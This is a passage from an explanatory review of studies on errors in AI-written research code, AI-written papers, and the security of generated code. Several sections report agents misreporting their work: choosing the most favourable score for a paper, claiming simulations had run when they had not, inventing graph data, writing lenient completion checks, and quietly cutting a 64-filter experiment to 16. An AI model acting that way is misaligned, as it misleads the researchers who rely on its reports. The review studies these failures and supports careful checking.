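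*DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLMs on tasks that did require code. Each LLM ran in an agent that could take up to 20 steps per task to write and run code in R, a programming language many statisticians use. The 100 tasks and their correct answers came from example scripts for R packages. The ten LLMs were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.1. On average they got 31.8% of the tasks right, with individual scores from 16% to 49%.

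Sun and colleagues then added a tool that searches the documentation of 8,191 R functions and gives the agent the three that best fit the request and the data. The average rose to 62.2%, and Grok 4.5 did best with 72%. The tool turned 333 wrong runs into correct ones. Since the total of correct runs rose by 304, it must also have turned 29 correct runs into wrong ones.

Many runs failed silently by finishing with a wrong answer. Without the search tool, 827 of the 1,000 runs finished, and 490 of those (59%) reported a wrong answer. With the tool, 965 of 1,000 finished, and 330 of those (34%) reported a wrong answer.

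In one task, the agent had to score how strongly stretches of DNA regulate genes. The correct first score was −0.2185. Without the documentation, the agent took the logarithm of a simple ratio of counts, stored the result under the name the request had used for the score, and reported −0.348. The code ran without errors, and the number had the right sign and a believable size.

Everyday error rates are probably lower than these. Many of the tasks depend on a specialised function, and the requests were meant to describe the problem without naming that function. A researcher who knows the field would often name the method. Requiring an exact match is also strict. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a general-purpose test and reported a p-value of 0.0015, while the test described in the request gives 0.001. Most readers would draw the same conclusion from either value.

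Better documentation did not reduce every type of error. The number of runs with a wrong count, shape or selection was 113 both with and without the search tool. In one task, all ten LLMs received the right page but reported numbers from a different model configuration than the one requested.

### Making an agent's choices checkable

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that makes some silent errors visible. When RADAR searches a collection of files, it records where each piece of information came from and how much of the file it has inspected. The agent then uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query, and declares the inputs to each query. Before a query runs, RADAR checks it against its records of those inputs.

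If the agent filters a table for the country "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", an ordinary program would carry on with an empty table. RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the values that do occur. It does this only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview might appear further down. In the task with the two rankings, RADAR blocked the join that had no pairing rule, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

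Yan and colleagues ran both systems with the same LLM on the same 1,054 tasks:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| No answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| of which wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| of which wrong transformation of the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |

Silent errors fell by 29% even though RADAR delivered more answers. Switching off its checks raised the number of silent errors from 289 to 377, and replacing its detailed file search with bare file information raised it to 409. RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks of one benchmark, by 5.5 percentage points. The same people designed RADAR and classified its errors, so an independent audit would be useful.

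Most of the improvement came from a drop in transformation errors, such as faulty joins, while errors of scope or selection hardly changed. The choice of which data to include may be the hardest part of an analysis to check automatically. A program can detect that a value does not occur in a column, but it cannot detect that the researcher meant a different group of patients. The filter that dropped 184 eyes was valid code, and the extra documentation in the R tasks did not reduce the number of wrong counts and selections.

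One of the three benchmarks, KramaBench, also has a human score. Its tasks require finding the right files in a large and varied collection and then analysing them. Human experts scored 0.768 out of 1. RADAR scored 0.723 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while DS-STAR scored 0.484 and 0.530 with the same models. RADAR came close to the human experts on these tasks, but neither was reliable enough for their results to be used unchecked.

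### Errors in working research code

Benchmarks have answer keys, but in ordinary research somebody has to notice that a plausible result is wrong. Two cases from 2026 show how that can happen.

The first concerns tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that most designs for fusion power plants use as fuel. Engineers need to predict how much of it will get stuck in a plant's materials. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to add two validation cases to TMAP8, an open-source program that makes such predictions. Each case compares the program's output with a real experiment.

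In one case, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to translate a published model of a lithium ceramic into a form that TMAP8 could run. Neutrons create defects in the ceramic that trap tritium, and heating repairs the defects and releases the tritium. The agent left out the term for this repair, a rate constant multiplied by the concentration of trapped tritium, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects.

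The agent had copied the gap from its source, the original paper, which Bhave and colleagues describe as ambiguous in one place and as omitting the term in another. Comparing the code with the paper would therefore not have exposed the problem. Automated checks alone did not find it either. Finding it required both testing and a human reviewer who thought about the physics.

Fitting the model to the data might have made the mistake harder to see, because adjusting the other parameters can compensate for a missing term. Once the developers had a working model, they adjusted its parameters to match the experiment, which cut the typical error from 23.1% to 9.2%.

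The other case was about deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten. The developers asked OpenAI's Codex to read the measurements off a published graph. It captured some of the trends but left out some data points and made up others, and it gave no sign that its output was unreliable. If the developers had trusted that output, they would have validated their simulation against partly made-up data. They read the graph by hand instead.

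The agents still saved a lot of time. Bhave and colleagues estimate that this kind of work took about 6 hours with an agent, compared with 4 to 5 days for a similar case without one, though they note that the comparison was not controlled. Even a full day of extra checking would leave most of that saving.

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter relied heavily on AI to write a new version of his algorithm for finding cosmic voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, quotes him describing it as ten times faster than the old version and able to handle surveys a hundred times larger. He learned that he had made an error while presenting the new version to collaborators in February.

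In an essay for Nautilus, Sutter recalls that ten minutes into a talk, a collaborator asked how the new code handled the edges of a survey. Sutter, who describes the code as fast and beautiful, answered easily. When the collaborator asked again and pointed, Sutter saw that the edge handling was wrong, along with everything that depended on it.

Survey edges are a known difficulty in finding voids. A survey covers only part of the sky, and a program that handles its boundary badly can mistake the end of the data for the start of a void. Sutter had 20 years of training and had checked the AI's reasoning as he worked, and each time it had answered without expressing doubt. The error was discovered because a colleague knew which part of the problem was difficult and kept asking about it.

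Neither case is a guide to how often such errors happen, because an error becomes a story only after somebody has caught it.

### Kinds of silent error

The errors so far fall into six kinds, if one includes the leaking test set that Samsonau describes in machine-learning code. The table gives an example of each, with a sign that might give it away:

| Kind of error | Example | Who reported it | Possible sign in the output |
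|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | A strict inequality drops 184 eyes | Wu and colleagues | A count that differs from the expected one |
| Wrong formula | A simple log ratio replaces a specialised score | Sun and colleagues | Often none |
| Wrong units | A reader takes an effect per letter for an effect per five letters | Wu and colleagues | An effect much larger or smaller than in earlier studies |
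| Leaked test data | The code rescales the training data with a mean that includes the test data | Samsonau | A test score that seems too good |
| Missing step | A simulation omits the repair of defects | Bhave and colleagues | A result that does not respond when it should |
| Invented data | An agent makes up points on a graph | Bhave and colleagues | Values that nobody can trace to a measurement |

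"Wrong formula" is the broadest of these kinds. It includes variables that do not belong in a model, such as the injection count, data in the wrong shape, such as the extra intervals that inflated the concordance, and the reversed sign in Chang's protein structures. Some errors fit more than one kind. For example, a join that loses a year of data is a mistake in a formula that results in a wrong population.

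No study has measured how common all six errors are. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, the largest category was wrong scope or selection, which roughly corresponds to a wrong population. The audit had a separate category for fabricated or unsupported data but none for leaked test data.

The signs in the last column help only if the researcher knows what to expect. A count of 5,794 eyes looks suspicious only to somebody who has worked out separately that there should be 5,978. A wrong formula is even harder to detect, because it can return a believable number from the right data in the right units. To find it, somebody has to read the formula or run the code on a case with a known answer.

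## Do the claims in an AI-written paper match its code?

Most of the errors described so far were in the analysis itself. An agent that also writes the paper can misreport what correct code did.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) tested five automated research systems on problems from computer engineering. One system, AI Scientist-v2, had to decide how to spread LLMs across graphics processors. Its final program scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39. The higher score came from a different version of the program, which the system had run as a side experiment. The LLM that wrote the paper had received results from every stage of the project and picked the most favourable one. A reviewer could read the final program line by line without finding this error, because it was only in the paper.

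### Fifteen open research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such papers. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless.

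Nine agents attempted all 15 projects, for a total of 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that included every condition for grading. It had to deliver a new paper, the code behind it and the logs (records that programs write as they run). Agents had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted any that stopped early, for up to five rounds.

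A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity means the work is honest and traceable. For example, every number in the paper must trace to a log. Completeness means all the required parts are there, such as a plan written before the experiments. Sufficiency means the result meets the scientist's own standard, such as matching an older method's accuracy with half the data.

Lee and colleagues split each condition into specific criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed if it passed at least three times. The strict rule required a submission to pass every criterion to meet a condition, while a looser rule required 90% of them.

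No submission met all three conditions under the strict rule, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity:

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Papers that met the integrity condition (of 15) | With the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| Six others | 54.4% to 66.5% | 0 | 0 |

The six others were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

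### What the papers got wrong

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the logs or other evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 submissions claimed work that the agent had not done. Many submissions failed in more than one way. Only two faked results outright, by presenting numbers typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

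The project on quantum noise required GLM-5.3 to run four reference simulations. While the first was still running and the other three had not started, the agent wrote a note saying that it had run all four and checked them against the original data. The first simulation then gave 0.21π, but an exact calculation gives −π.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found examples of the other two failures in the grader's written reasons. One paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Another reported training for 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Such differences are hard to notice because the paper describes something close to what the agent did.

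### Why the agents missed their own errors

Lee and colleagues also examined the step-by-step records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but the launch script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the same script. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

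GLM-5.3 made a worse mistake in a project on colour perception when it calculated the variance inflation factor, which measures how far one predictor in a regression overlaps with the others. The formula is 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the predictor's variation that the others explain. The agent's checklist gave this formula and marked it as passed, but the code computed 1/*R*². If *R*² is 0.9, the correct factor is 10, which indicates heavy overlap, but the code returns 1.1, which suggests very little.

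In 21 submissions, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. One project required an image-processing experiment with 64 filters. GLM-5.3 estimated that six runs would take 30 hours and used 16 filters instead, although it had no deadline. Its final message gave the number 16 but did not mention that the scientist had asked for 64.

In 34 submissions, the agent identified a requirement it had missed and reported it instead of trying again. This is less serious for a reader, since a paper that discloses a missed requirement can still be accurate.

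These behaviours plausibly explain the failures, but the evidence has gaps. Claude Opus 5 proposed the labels, and three of the researchers then checked them. The 64 submissions came from seven of the nine agents, with none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The six submissions without lenient self-checking were all by GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the seven agents that ever met the integrity condition. That fits the explanation, but there were too few successes to show that lenient checking caused the failures.

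### How far to trust the grading

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced all these verdicts, and OpenAI's agents got the two highest strict scores. To test whether the grader mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions using the same criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both graders found the fewest failures in the OpenAI agents' work, so grader bias is unlikely to explain their whole lead. But nobody determined which grader was right where they disagreed, and the true number of integrity failures could be well below 114.

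Lee and colleagues compared the grading with the judgement of the scientists, who each read three anonymous AI-written papers. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the grader agreed with all of them. They also listed 133 weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The grading criteria covered 94% of these, and the grader agreed with 83% of those covered. However, the scientists did not check the papers against code and logs, so their agreement with the grader provides little evidence of whether the integrity verdicts are correct. Because the comparison included only criticisms, it also cannot show how often the grader faults good work.

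The all-or-nothing rule is severe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity criteria across the 135 submissions, or about 18 each. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each one independently would fail at least one in about 60% of its papers. But most of the submissions that failed missed more than one criterion. They missed about four on average, and the 90% rule, which usually allows one miss, raises the number that met the integrity condition only from 21 to 31.

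The looser rule changes the results more for the other conditions. Under that rule, GPT-6 Astra completes 8 of its 15 submissions and meets the scientist's standard in 4. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each meet that standard in 3, and Claude Fable 5 meets it in 2.

The tasks were hard and no scientist did them for comparison, so the zero for sufficiency is little evidence about routine data analysis. Difficulty is a poor excuse for an integrity failure, though, because an agent can report that it could not finish an experiment. Papers written by people would also do badly under a rule that allows no errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

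Newer models met the integrity condition much more often than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 never met it and Claude Opus 5.5 met it four times, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met it six times and GPT-6 Astra met it 11 times.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number that contradicts the logs may be invented, or it may be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched by hand for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had the right source, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear in any usable form.

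The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had already approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Some examples:

| What the paper reported | Where the number occurred |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of the new method, 0.9992 | A run of the older method used for comparison |
| An average over three runs | One of the runs |
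| The error of the new method, 0.045 | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

The last example points to a weakness in the 81% estimate. Result files hold so many numbers that some will match a reported number by chance. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files. The estimate could therefore easily count an invented number as one taken from the wrong source. The first three examples are better evidence of misattribution, because each number came from a closely related result.

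The same problem rules out the obvious automated check, which is to search the files for the reported number. That check accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the matching result. It computes

score = shared words / √(words in either place × words around the number in the paper)

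If eight words surround the number and the label has four words, three of which are among those eight, then there are nine different words in all, and the score is 3/√(9 × 8), or about 0.35. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search for up to ten nearby values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583, and approves the number only if it scores higher than all of them.

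The checker matched one paper's entropy of 0.8749 bits to a result of 0.87487 labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` and approved it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The checker did not approve it because the best match was a configuration setting.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker approved in the hand-labelled sample, 78 (92%) had the right source. Approval is therefore good evidence that a number came from the stated experiment, though the analysis behind it may still be faulty. The checker failed to approve most of the traceable numbers, and more than half of the numbers it left unapproved were fine, so a lack of approval is only a reason to check the number.

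Claude Opus 5.5, given the same extracts as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two methods agreed on 52 of the numbers not used to tune either one, and 51 of those had the right source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. It approved 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of each other agent's. Because the checker contains no LLM, these results give some independent support for the OpenAI agents' lead. However, only four of GPT-6 Astra's submissions were included, and clearer file labels may explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 14% of its numbers approved, despite passing 90% of its integrity criteria. Only two or three of the grader's criteria per paper covered tracing numbers, so it may have checked the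 headline results and missed problems elsewhere.

### Rerunning the code is not enough

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a paper is sound if its code reproduces its numbers. They used reports by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models, and examined the 96 of its 188 projects that had enough code and data to audit. Claude models searched for possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers verified them.

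Of the 96 projects, 28 had confirmed problems, mostly test data that had leaked into training or methods that differed from their description. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but 8 of these (24%) had a confirmed problem, compared with 32% of the other 63. A successful rerun was therefore only weak evidence that the report described the code correctly. One report claimed that adding each subject's estimated chance of receiving a treatment reduced error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique.

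How a system passes results to the paper can greatly affect whether the paper's claims match its code. All five systems in the study by Meng and colleagues used the same LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In AutoResearchClaw, the LLM that wrote the paper never saw the program's logic, and the described method matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers. ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built at Google, attaches a log line to each number as it writes and checks the claims before finishing. Its described method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers, and its reported scores were correct in all 12 papers where they could be tested.

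Of the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers, 627 matched their attached log lines. The check allows a difference of 5%, so it could miss small discrepancies. It also compares only the values, so a real score from the wrong experiment, like the 25.39, would pass if its log line came from that same experiment.

A second agent can also catch false reports. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a coordinating agent had explicit instructions to double-check the work of the agents under it. Those agents invented or misrepresented results five times while producing two papers. The coordinator caught all five, and none reached the final drafts.

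## How often is generated code insecure, and what does that expose in research?

Checks for wrong results do not reveal vulnerabilities, so security researchers measure vulnerabilities separately. Nearly all of their evidence comes from commercial and open-source software. How far it applies to a research script depends on who has access to the script and which data and systems it can use.

### The first studies

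In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They gave it tasks in which a careless solution would be insecure, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. This figure does not estimate how much everyday code is insecure, because they chose the tasks for their risk, and a script that draws a histogram, for example, offers far fewer chances for security flaws.

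Perry and colleagues (2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than participants without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their study, students with an assistant made serious security mistakes at most 10% more often than students without one. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, describe Sandoval's assisted group as the more secure one.

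Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry's participants did tasks such as encrypting a message, where an outdated method appears to work as well as a secure one. Sandoval's students wrote a shopping-list program in C, where the typical mistake is mishandling memory, which students often do even without AI help. Both studies used early models, so they are better evidence about people's habits than about the code LLMs write today.

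### Scans of public code

In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by searching for comments that credited an AI tool. The tool was ChatGPT in about 92% of cases. They checked the files with CodeQL, a static analyser, which reads source code without running it and flags patterns that security experts consider dangerous. CodeQL flagged at least one CWE class (a catalogued type of software weakness) in 12.1% of the files. The share was between 16.2% and 18.5% for Python, depending on the AI tool, and about 9% for JavaScript.

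Some of the flagged files may contain nothing an attacker could use, because the rules also cover reliability and maintainability. But analysers also miss many flaws. In the SecurityEval study, which introduced a set of security-sensitive coding tasks, CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of the samples Copilot had written, while people who read the code found it in 74%, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). Schreiber and Tippe did not scan human-written files for comparison, so their 12.1% does not show whether AI made the code any worse.

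The company Veracode reports much higher rates. It gave 80 tasks to more than 100 LLMs and found a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a failure rate of 44%, and 32% for the best model, GPT-5.5. Veracode sells tools that find and fix such flaws, and its announcement recommends them.

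The 45% figure also depends heavily on the tasks, each of which could be done in a secure or an insecure way. Like Pearce's 40%, it is therefore a rate for risky tasks. Most files on GitHub involve no such choice, which helps explain why Schreiber and Tippe's rate is so much lower.

Python had the highest rate of flagged files in the GitHub study, but it was the safest language in Veracode's 2026 tests, with 63% of programs passing. Java was the worst in those tests, with 30%. The choice of tasks probably also explains why the two sets of results disagree about Python. Neither result is a good reason for a researcher to change language.

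### Attacks on running programs

Another way to measure security is to attack the finished program. In *BaxBench* (2025), an LLM writes the server side of a web application from a specification. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark starts each program in isolation, tests whether it works, and then sends it hostile requests. For example, it may place a marked file outside the folder that visitors are allowed to read and check whether a request can retrieve it.

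In the original *BaxBench* tests, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each LLM's correct programs.

A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write new attacks for the BaxBench applications. These attacks flagged security flaws in more than twice as many programs as the experts' original attacks had. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so the original benchmark had missed many real flaws.

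Von Arx and colleagues also used their method to build AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best:

| Applications | Programs that worked | Worked and withstood the attacks | Working programs that failed an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 83% | 25% | 70% |

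The hard applications were harder to secure than the easy ones, though no harder to get working. They have about five points at which a visitor can send a request, while the easy ones have one, so there are more places where a safeguard can be missing. A researcher who checks only whether a larger program works would miss the added risk.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for real-world tasks in existing projects.

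*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports results for the strongest models of October 2026. The closed models wrote correct and secure programs for 56% to 59% of the BaxBench tasks, and the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did so for 40% to 52%. These scores look no better than the 60% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved a year earlier, but the test conditions may differ. For example, Von Arx and colleagues left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources because those tests were often unreliable.

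### Whether newer models are safer

Comparing successive models under the same conditions gives a clearer answer. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 LLMs from seven companies, covering three successive generations from each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks, and the researchers ran each program on both ordinary input and an attack. They did not ask for secure code. Their main measure was

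gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

In all seven families, the latest flagship model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the earliest one did. The gap remained for all the latest models, ranging from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models can improve even when the gap stays about the same. Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap barely changed, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The researchers' figures imply that the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%, and that share matters most to someone who already has a working program.

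Averages can also hide new weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped using `eval` unsafely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to doing so. Almost every working program from the latest DeepSeek models was insecure if the task involved loading saved objects from an untrusted source. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) reports that on 26 risky Python tasks, two static analysers found no problems in 47% of the first drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 35% of those from its successor, Sonnet 5.

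Researchers who run a small model on their own computer to keep data private may get less secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between small and large models of the same generation. Thirteen showed no significant difference, but in eight of the other nine the small model had the wider security gap.

Veracode's conclusion that security has stalled does not necessarily conflict with these results. Its average covers more than 100 models, and an average over a changing collection can stay flat while each company's models improve.

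A well-designed library can improve security more than a better model can. In one type of task, which required checking the digital signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library cannot read a token until the programmer states which signing method to accept, so nearly all the Python programs did this. The insecure Go programs checked the signature but accepted signing methods they should have rejected.

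### Agents copy the flaws around them

Most benchmarks start with an empty folder or a short piece of code, but a coding agent usually starts by reading what is already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a study from ETH Zurich, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick up flaws from existing code by giving them identical tasks in versions of a project that differed only in how secure the nearby code was.

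Their more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. Each task was based on a known memory flaw, such as a missing check that data fits into the memory reserved for it. The researchers removed the code that had contained the flaw and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safeguard in one version and lacked it in the other.

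The agent then filled in the missing part. The researchers built the program and ran it on an input that had triggered the original flaw. If the program crashed, the agent had recreated the flaw. Each of five agents did every task five times in each version.

All five agents did much worse when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. Since the task and the test were the same in both versions, the surrounding code must have caused the difference.

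The 35.4-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the benefit of good ones, and these tasks had no neutral version that could separate the two. The researchers also chose places where similar code existed, so the effect on an average task is probably smaller. A task counted as a success if the program built and handled one particular input without failing, which does not prove that the code was correct or free of other flaws.

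In the other experiment, three agents wrote 96 web applications, either in an empty project or next to finished applications that they did not need for the task. Compared with the empty project, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new program made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

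Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to check their own insecure code for bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Lack of knowledge therefore does not explain most of the failures in C and C++. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the answer was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

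The agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in its final message in 11.8% of the cases where it had written the flaw, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. Asking the agent to review its work is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort. But the researchers asked only about insecure code, so the 69.9% figure does not measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about secure code.

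A laboratory's old scripts could affect an agent as the insecure projects did. If every script contains the database password, an agent that follows their conventions may also put the password in new scripts.

### Asking for secure code

Sun and colleagues also tested adding a single sentence to the request, including one that told the agent to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 91% to 100% of runs with secure code nearby, and from 42% to 68% with insecure code nearby. The reminder also helped every agent that wrote web applications in an empty project.

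Another version warned the agent not to bring in bugs from existing code. With either sentence, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code shrank for all five agents but remained between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code. It seems to have made the agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad.

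The common request to follow the project's existing style instead widened the gap, to between 39 and 55 points in the C and C++ projects. A researcher who wants consistent code can still ask for it, but should first fix the script that serves as the example.

Surikov tested a more elaborate approach, in which a second LLM looked for vulnerabilities and the model that wrote the code then revised it. Static analysers found 42% fewer problems in the revised code, or 57% fewer if the model also received the analysers' warnings. The 57% figure is somewhat inflated, because the same analysers supplied the warnings and judged the result. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced a new type of problem, so the code needs another scan after each revision.

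### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its user wants, but they seldom check whether an attacker could misuse it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerable code that passes such tests. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved writing a secure program or fixing a known vulnerability, and obtained 1,030 usable records of the agents' work.

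Automatic checks flagged 252 programs that had passed the functional tests but might be insecure. Manual review confirmed 170 of them, so about a third of the warnings were false alarms. The confirmed cases make up 16.5% of the records, but this rate can't be generalized to all agents because the researchers chose tasks that would show different kinds of failure, and every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

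The study is more useful for how the failures happened. In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a safeguard that the task needed. Often it kept a dangerous function and changed the code around it. In one task, the program built an operating system command from text supplied by a user, so a user could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command in the same way. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

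In another 36 cases, the agent added a safeguard that did not work properly. One program was supposed to keep users inside a particular folder, but it compared file paths as plain text. Such a check can mistake `/data/study_private` for part of `/data/study`, because the first path begins with the second. A faulty check may be harder to catch in review than a missing one, because the code appears to handle the problem.

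In the remaining 52 cases, the agent added a vulnerability that the original code did not have. These cases are the most worrying for anyone who uses an agent to fix security problems. In ten of them, the agent wrote a password or another secret directly into the program. Some of the new flaws were in configuration files and other extras that the agent produced along with the repair, where someone who reads only the main script would miss them.

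### Packages that do not exist

Most research scripts depend on packages, collections of code that other people have published. Python users usually install them from PyPI, a public registry that accepts new packages without reviewing them. LLM output sometimes includes instructions to install a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails and the user loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has published harmful code under that name, the installation succeeds and the code can run with the user's full permissions.

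This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) conducted the first large study of the problem, collecting 576,000 pieces of code from 16 LLMs. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

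Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions referred to packages that do not exist. The best commercial models of 2024 were already at this level, so the main change is that a leading open model now matches them.

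When Churilov tested models on questions about Python, between 3.9% and 5.9% of answers included at least one package that does not exist. At a rate of 4%, a researcher who asked 30 unrelated questions would have about a 70% chance of encountering one. The risk may be lower with a coding agent that can look packages up, which the tested models could not do.

Attackers seem to have used few of these names so far. By early November, people had registered 25 of 2,282 names that the models invented in April 2026. One of the 25 had contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

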